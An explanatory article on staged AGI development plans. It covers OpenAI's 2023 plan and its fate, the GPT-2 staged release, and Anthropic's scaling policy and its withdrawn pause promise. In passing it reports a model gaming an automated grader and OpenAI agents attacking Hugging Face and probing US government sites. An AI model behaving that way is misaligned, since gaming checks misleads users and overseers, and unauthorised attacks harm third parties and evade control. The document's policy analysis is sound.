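# Staged plans for building AGI, and the objections about racing and time for alignment

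## What is a staged plan for AGI?

A staged plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a developer's published plan to build increasingly capable AI in steps, with stronger precautions at later steps. OpenAI published one in 2023, and Anthropic published a policy that tied building stronger models to safeguards. Both companies think the technology could do enormous harm. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 plan that it would operate "as if these risks are existential", meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It also wrote that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. A staged plan is meant to explain how a developer that holds both views can keep building safely.

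The leading AI developers in December 2026 are three American companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Chinese developers are some months behind. Which model ranks first depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but rated it poor at software engineering. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. The organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Yet the strongest models still fall short at some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra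 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### The basic terms

**AGI** is AI that is generally at least as capable as people, but definitions vary widely, even within one company. In 2023, OpenAI described it as "generally smarter than humans". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks and earns at least $100 billion in profit. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, required only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

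One of Mollick's trials illustrates the "almost". He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website on all 35 major works, annotated from Auden's own scholarship. Mollick thought this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and Fable did not notice either fault until he pointed it out. Others have used a lower standard for AGI or interpreted the evidence more generously. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

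**Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Claude found the Riemann proof with a mathematician guiding the search, in a subject where computers can check every step. A superintelligence would produce comparable results without help, as readily in drug design or military strategy as in mathematics.

**Alignment** means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and also refers to research towards that goal. A capable system is not necessarily aligned. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what the user wanted and shapes its work to score well with an automated grader. This fault wastes the user's time in a chatbot, but could do far more damage in a system that ran a power grid or a research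 laboratory.

A **timeline** is the time left until AI reaches a given level, here usually the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a median of three years to AGI. It starts from the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks this length and had earlier estimated that it doubled every seven months. The analysis put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling in under four months, but forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

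**Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose the first human-level system appeared in January 2028. If superintelligence followed in 2040, legislators and researchers would have twelve years and a long series of models to learn from. If it followed by December 2028, they would have less than a year and might have only one or two models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, but that it expected the last stretch to go quickly even if the start was slow.

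**Recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, would be one cause of a fast takeoff. The first step is already visible. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The company warned that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

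METR looked for a better measure inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz added that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. A doubled pace also doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, since each new model has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next advance.

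### Two meanings of "staged"

Two ideas share the word "staged", and a company can follow one of them without the other.

The first is gradual release, in which the public gets access to each model before a stronger one exists. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. Real use turns up faults and abuses that laboratory tests miss, and people get time to adjust. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, which "requires time".

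How much a developer learns this way depends on the size of the steps. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them.

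The other idea is conditional scaling, in which each level of capability must have matching safeguards before work continues. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as automating AI research, and tests its models for it as they improve. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have the promised safeguards in place or pause work.

A staged plan then depends on its measurements, and in 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed about one. Anthropic had set an "early warning threshold" for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such disagreements may become more common. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,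 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Gradual release governs the order and size of a developer's steps but, on its own, includes no stopping point, so a company could follow it faithfully and still cause a catastrophe. Conditional scaling does include a stopping point, and could in principle bind a company that released nothing at all. Mowshowitz has argued that gradual release needs something similar. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* supports iterative deployment for present models, but only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

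In practice companies mix the two. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its new model, Mythos, and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology. Anthropic had put a condition on release and kept to it for a while, but full conditional scaling also covers whether the company may train a stronger model. And during those months the public was using weaker models while a stronger one was already in use elsewhere, so people were not getting to know each model before a stronger one existed.

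### GPT-2 and the dispute over its meaning

OpenAI first tried a staged approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that is weak by today's standards. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write about a page of coherent prose, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model because the company feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news articles and spam.

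OpenAI instead released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) against 1.5 billion in the full model. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, according to its six-month review. The company called this "staged release" and said it was meant to give people time to assess the models and judge the effects of each stage before the next. It also said in August that misuse of the latest version, or a worrying result from its research partners, could change its plan to release the full model. So the episode had some of both ideas, with a gradual release and a loose condition attached. It differed from today's iterative deployment in that the strongest model already existed when the first version was released.

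The partners found grounds for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones. Because the last rise was small, OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model, which it did in November 2019. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Withholding the model had also become less useful by then, since more than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

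Nolan recalls that many academic researchers called the warnings overblown at the time, and some suspected a publicity stunt. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that weighing a model's potential misuse before releasing it was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

Six years later, OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. In its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

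Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 rested on a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment. He was more worried that the company seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding a model back. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

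The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account, though he helped write them. They give misuse of GPT-2 itself as the reason for withholding it, and do not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. They also give some support to OpenAI's later account on one point, because the company called the release an experiment and hoped it would serve as a test case for developers of more powerful models. The release was practice for later models, but only in how to release them in steps. Mowshowitz added that the worry looks silly only in hindsight. The critics had wanted the whole model published at once, and a developer cannot take a published model back.

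In April 2026, Altman wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He thus agrees with Brundage that iterative deployment grew out of the GPT-2 episode, while still holding that the fear was wrong. He did not say whether the caution was reasonable given what OpenAI knew in 2019, which is the question that matters for the next model whose effects nobody can predict. In the same statement, he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to make sure that serious alignment problems were "sufficiently solved" before it went further, but he named no threshold for this.

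Critics of staged plans make two main objections. One is that a developer who keeps building, however carefully, pushes its rivals to build faster and so adds to a race in which it becomes harder to be cautious. The other is that each step towards AGI leaves researchers with less of the time they need to solve alignment.

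## What did OpenAI's plan commit it to, and what became of the commitments?

OpenAI published its plan, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, about three months after it launched ChatGPT. Much of it sounds like a set of commitments, but the wording left OpenAI a lot of discretion. In some passages the company described what it was already doing, in a few it promised to act under certain conditions, and in others it called a precaution important, or possibly important later, without promising to take it.

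### Practices, promises and hopes

OpenAI was already releasing its systems gradually. It wanted people to adjust and governments to write rules "while the stakes are relatively low", but it set no minimum interval between releases. It also said it was "becoming increasingly cautious" about creating and deploying its systems as they got closer to AGI, and expected to be more careful than many users would like, but it did not list the extra precautions.

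A nonprofit already governed OpenAI and could override its commercial interests, even cancelling the company's obligations to its shareholders if safety required it. A cap limited how much those shareholders could earn. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, committed the company to help a safer rival in some circumstances. These were the firmest parts of the plan because each had a legal form or a fixed text that outsiders could check later.

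Apart from the Charter's promise to help a rival, only one promise to act depended on a condition. OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. Those harms included helping malicious actors and speeding up an unsafe race. OpenAI did not say how far the balance would have to shift, or what it would do instead.

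The plan's other proposals were hopes rather than commitments. OpenAI thought it important that developers like itself "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", but promised only to say more about this later in the year. It said that at some point it "may be important" to get independent review before training a new system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their computing power grows. OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. It did not offer to write these standards, though it later adopted its own rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework.

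OpenAI's vaguest hope was about the pace of safety work. It argued that safety and capability research often have to advance together, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it added that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" had to increase. Taken literally, this means that if capabilities start to advance twice as fast, safety research has to more than double its pace. But there is no agreed unit for either kind of progress, and OpenAI did not suggest one, so nobody can show whether it has met this standard.

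### The promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When it set up its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its own investors got nothing.

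As the clause stands, OpenAI itself would decide when it had to give up the race. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem when the plan was new, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He called the clause a great start, but asked who would estimate the chance of success, define AGI and judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. He suggested that OpenAI publish firmer plans setting out which events would activate its commitments and what it would then do. OpenAI has since accepted an outside judge for a commercial purpose, in an October 2025 deal with Microsoft that provides for an independent panel to verify AGI (Fortune, 2025).

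By 2026, whether the clause applied could depend on who was judging. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The forecast from early 2026 that gave a median of three years to AGI implied a less than even chance that anyone would build it within two years, and a lower chance for any single rival. If Mollick was right that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, Anthropic would easily meet the clause's condition, provided that OpenAI accepted it as a safety-conscious project. If Brockman was right that AGI had already arrived, it is too late for the clause to serve its purpose. OpenAI could defend any of these readings, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

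Altman's April 2026 statement, *Our principles*, omits the clause. Its five headings are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and it does not promise that OpenAI will stand aside for anyone. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer stand aside, but the documents do not fully support this. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which is still on OpenAI's website. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its for-profit company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use.

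So the promise formally stands, but OpenAI's chief executive left it out of his account of the company's guiding principles. In the same document, he pledged to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not say whether the clause still applies.

### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander's broader complaint was that OpenAI promised to do everything right at some indefinite later point, but neither apologised for behaving like a normal AI company nor planned to stop. He felt as an environmentalist might if ExxonMobil consulted the leading climate activists and promised to do everything they recommended "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". The environmentalist might be grateful, but then wonder whether the threat becomes real at a single, noticeable moment, whether that moment is still ahead, and what the company means to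 do until then. Even an honest oil company might keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes, because the proof would oblige it to stop pumping oil.

He conceded that the promise was more believable from OpenAI than from ExxonMobil. Every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, but AI might do little harm until it reaches a certain level, so an AI developer has a better reason to change its behaviour later.

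OpenAI's own reason for waiting was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which "makes planning in a vacuum very difficult". It wanted to learn from weaker systems so that the world would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". On this view, detailed precautions written in 2023 for systems nobody had seen would probably have been wrong.

This is a good reason to leave the precautions open, but a much weaker reason to leave open who decides when they are due. OpenAI could have settled that in 2023 without knowing anything about later models. Alexander suggested a remedy of this kind. In his analogy, ExxonMobil would make a legally binding promise to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming, and leave the details of policy for later.

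OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026, which partly answers his fear that the moment would never come. It halted development in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. No catastrophe forced either pause, but both followed trouble outside the company's own systems, and OpenAI judged for itself when to restart. It said it would resume training after the September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

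### The cap on returns

The cap dates from 2019, when OpenAI wanted to raise billions of dollars for computing without becoming an ordinary company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to the cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated later caps investor by investor, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

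OpenAI capped investors' returns for reasons of fairness and safety. Altman said in 2020 that if the company succeeded, it might capture an almost unimaginable share of all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The remark appears in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The 2023 plan relied on the safety reason. A company whose investors can earn without limit has more to gain from releasing something "potentially catastrophically dangerous".

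OpenAI announced the end of the cap in May 2025. In a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that serving everyone who wanted AI would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. Investors had also been pressing for the change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that $6.6 billion raised in 2024 would have turned into debt if OpenAI had not restructured.

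Altman's argument about many companies addresses the worry about fairness fairly well, since strong competitors make it less likely that one firm's investors will capture most of the gains from AGI. It does little to address the worry about safety, because competition gives each company more reason to release early, and the cap was one of the few things that weakened that incentive.

Since October 2025 all shareholders have owned ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Under the old arrangement, every dollar above the investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the nonprofit gets about 26 cents of each extra dollar, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold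 over 15 years. The difference matters most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is the case the cap was designed for.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, presented the change as a gain for the mission. He wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives, and would start with $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit does get money sooner this way, but its wealth now rises and falls with the share price of the company it is supposed to restrain.

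### Control by the nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business, largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

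On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These terms are more specific than anything in the 2023 plan, and they carry some legal force because the California Attorney General can take disputes over them to a court in San Francisco. But the nonprofit's board can choose to give up its controlling shares, although it must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The terms also include no equivalent of the power to cancel obligations to shareholders.

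Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission, but regretted that it did not explicitly extend to other areas where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

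The overlap between the boards is a more practical problem, because most of the nonprofit's directors would have to overrule a board they sit on to overrule the company on safety. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined in September 2026.

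Some of the criticism overstates the change. Gioino wrote that the nonprofit had given up 74% of its control, but 74% is the share of stock that others hold, and the nonprofit still appoints the whole board. She also reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, nearly matches the sentence in the 2018 Charter, so dropping the word is weak evidence of a new attitude. Still, Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the change, argued that it is harder to hold the boards accountable when the mission doesn't explicitly mention safety.

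### Audits, standards and limits

OpenAI has made some progress on audits, mostly in late 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, introduced a pilot in which the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This gives outsiders a closer look than testing a finished model would. But it is still a pilot, and the 2023 plan mentioned audits before each new release. OpenAI has also asked California's governor to strengthen state law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which notes that the company's own reforms remain voluntary.

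The same critics say OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. This is weak evidence that safety progress was falling relative to capability progress, since people can continue the same research elsewhere in a company.

OpenAI has moved away from the restraint on computing power it once considered. Altman acknowledged in April 2026 that the company was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and defended this as a way to make AI cheap for everyone. OpenAI returned to the idea of agreed limits that November, but proposed limiting what models can do instead of how fast their computing power grows. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to use perplexity as a shared measure.

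Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

A week later Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

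OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and said its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal falls short of the public standards OpenAI wanted in 2023, though it is the closest the company has come to them.

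The table follows each of the main promises and hopes to December 2026.

| Promise or hope in 2023 | Trigger | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release models gradually | None, already OpenAI's practice | OpenAI | Continues; Altman reaffirmed it in April 2026 |
| Become more cautious near AGI | Systems getting "closer to AGI" | OpenAI | Two pauses in 2026, both after incidents |
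| Change the approach to continuous deployment | A shift in the balance of benefits and harms | OpenAI | Gradual release remains the stated strategy |
| Independent audits before release | None | Nobody named | A pilot with four outside organisations |
| Independent review before training | "At some point" | Nobody named | Not among California's conditions for the restructuring |
| Limits on the growth of training compute | "At some point", by agreement | The leading developers | OpenAI is buying far more compute and proposes limits on capability instead |
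| Public standards for stopping a training run | None | Nobody named | OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds but no figure for the first |
| A rising ratio of safety to capability progress | None | Nobody named | Impossible to check without a measure |
| Stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Typically a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | OpenAI, by default | Still in the Charter, absent from *Our principles*; OpenAI still competes |
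| Capped returns | None, already in force | OpenAI and its investors, by contract | OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025 |
| Nonprofit control | None, already in force | The nonprofit's board, with two attorneys general watching | Survives, with nine of 11 directors on both boards |

### The plan of June 2026

OpenAI published a new plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), on 8 June 2026. It divides the company's history into phases. OpenAI began with research towards AGI, then became a product company that learned from how people used its systems. It was now entering a "third phase", in which the main task was to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy enough for every person and organisation to use. The plan set three goals for this phase: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while trying to ensure that people share the gains widely,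 and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

OpenAI's argument for releasing AI has changed since 2023. Its main safety argument then was that gradual release gave everyone time to learn, though it also wanted wide use partly for its own sake. Altman and Pachocki rely more on distribution itself. They believe the world is safer when many people and institutions hold power than when a few companies or governments do, because more of them can help build "resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies added seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests.

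One weakness of the comparison is that societies added many of those protections after years of fatal accidents, which they could survive and learn from. They might not be able to do that with an engineered pathogen, a danger Altman had raised in April. In 2023 OpenAI had named "empowering malicious actors" as one of the harms that could make it change its approach to deployment, and giving everyone AGI would include giving it to such actors. Altman and Pachocki write that powerful systems must stay safe and under human control, but they do not name a capability that OpenAI would withhold until society was ready.

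Their plan also does not revive the missing commitments. It has no audit requirement, no promise to help a safer rival and no condition under which OpenAI would stop. It came out on the day that OpenAI announced a confidential filing for a possible public share sale, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Having public shareholders would put more pressure on OpenAI to keep releasing products, although its directors would still have to consider only the mission on safety matters.

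The June plan is firmer than its predecessor in one respect, coordination among developers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that coordinating to slow down "at critical junctures" would likely be important. Altman and Pachocki now support an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and alignment can keep pace. They support it because, they write, commercial and national competition creates incentives that are "hard to escape". "Keep pace" is a lower standard than the rising ratio of 2023, but a body with the power to slow every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being cautious alone.

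OpenAI's commitments do not specify who would decide that a slowdown was needed, and neither did its November proposal for capability limits. Any organisation making that decision would also need the American government's support. In the same week as OpenAI's September pause, President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

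## What did companies promise about pausing, and why did Anthropic drop its promise?

A pause condition is a stated circumstance in which a developer promises to stop training or releasing models. Neither of OpenAI's plans contains one, but Anthropic made one central to its safety policy. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic revised the policy several times and withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026.

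### How the promise worked

Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters on dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

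A promise to stop before models become dangerous is useful only if the tests give some warning. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests would start to flag models at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous. If a model with 100 units of effective compute is not flagged, the danger should lie beyond 600 units. The next tests come at 400, so no model should become dangerous between tests.

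The calculation assumes that abilities grow predictably with compute. According to the change log in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 did well enough on quick biology tests that Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. This did not prove that the model was dangerous, since answering questions about biology is easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. But the policy put the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, switched on the ASL-3 safeguards and released it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had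 later supported an extensive laboratory trial, but that the results were ambiguous and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.

Anthropic described the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied at the time as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic could have used temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it would have had to keep the model from users and stop training equally capable models until its security was adequate.

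That version took effect in the same month, and it also made ASL-3 security easier to achieve by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users who might find a way around the filters. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing shows that a company can relax a voluntary promise shortly before it has to keep it.

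### The promises of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It rates a capability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The table compares both frameworks with Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

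| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | No general condition; delays in two cases that depend on competitors | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed duty to stop |
| Before internal use | No fixed condition; a published analysis within 30 days if a model adds significant risk | Security controls at High; further safeguards during development at Critical | A safety review before large-scale use of models that reach advanced levels in AI research |
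| Before release | A published risk analysis for significantly more capable models; ASL-3 protections for weapons risks | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk at High | A safety review once a model reaches a critical level |
| If a rival acts without safeguards | Company plans stand; the wider recommendations do not bind Anthropic alone | OpenAI may loosen its requirements, under conditions | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

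OpenAI's framework has the clearest stopping rule for training, but the rule applies very late. It takes effect when a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it can do AI research better than the best people, or if it helps produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold and speed up much more before OpenAI's rule would stop it.

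OpenAI can also relax its rules if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

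### What version 3.0 removed, and what replaced it

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the general duty to pause and the plan to attach a fixed list of safeguards to each future capability level. It turned some of its old requirements into plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do. It turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

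The difference is largest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level make a strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that no insider, including its chief executive, could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Anthropic's plans for itself include ambitious security research, full records of critical development work (with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models), and systematic tests of alignment. Most of these plans describe work the company will do rather than how safe its models must be, so Anthropic could complete all of that work and still find that its models were not safe enough to meet its recommendations.

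A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dates for such work. Its goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic says it will grade its own progress. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" when it set the target, so the goal was not trivial, but the company also judged whether it had succeeded.

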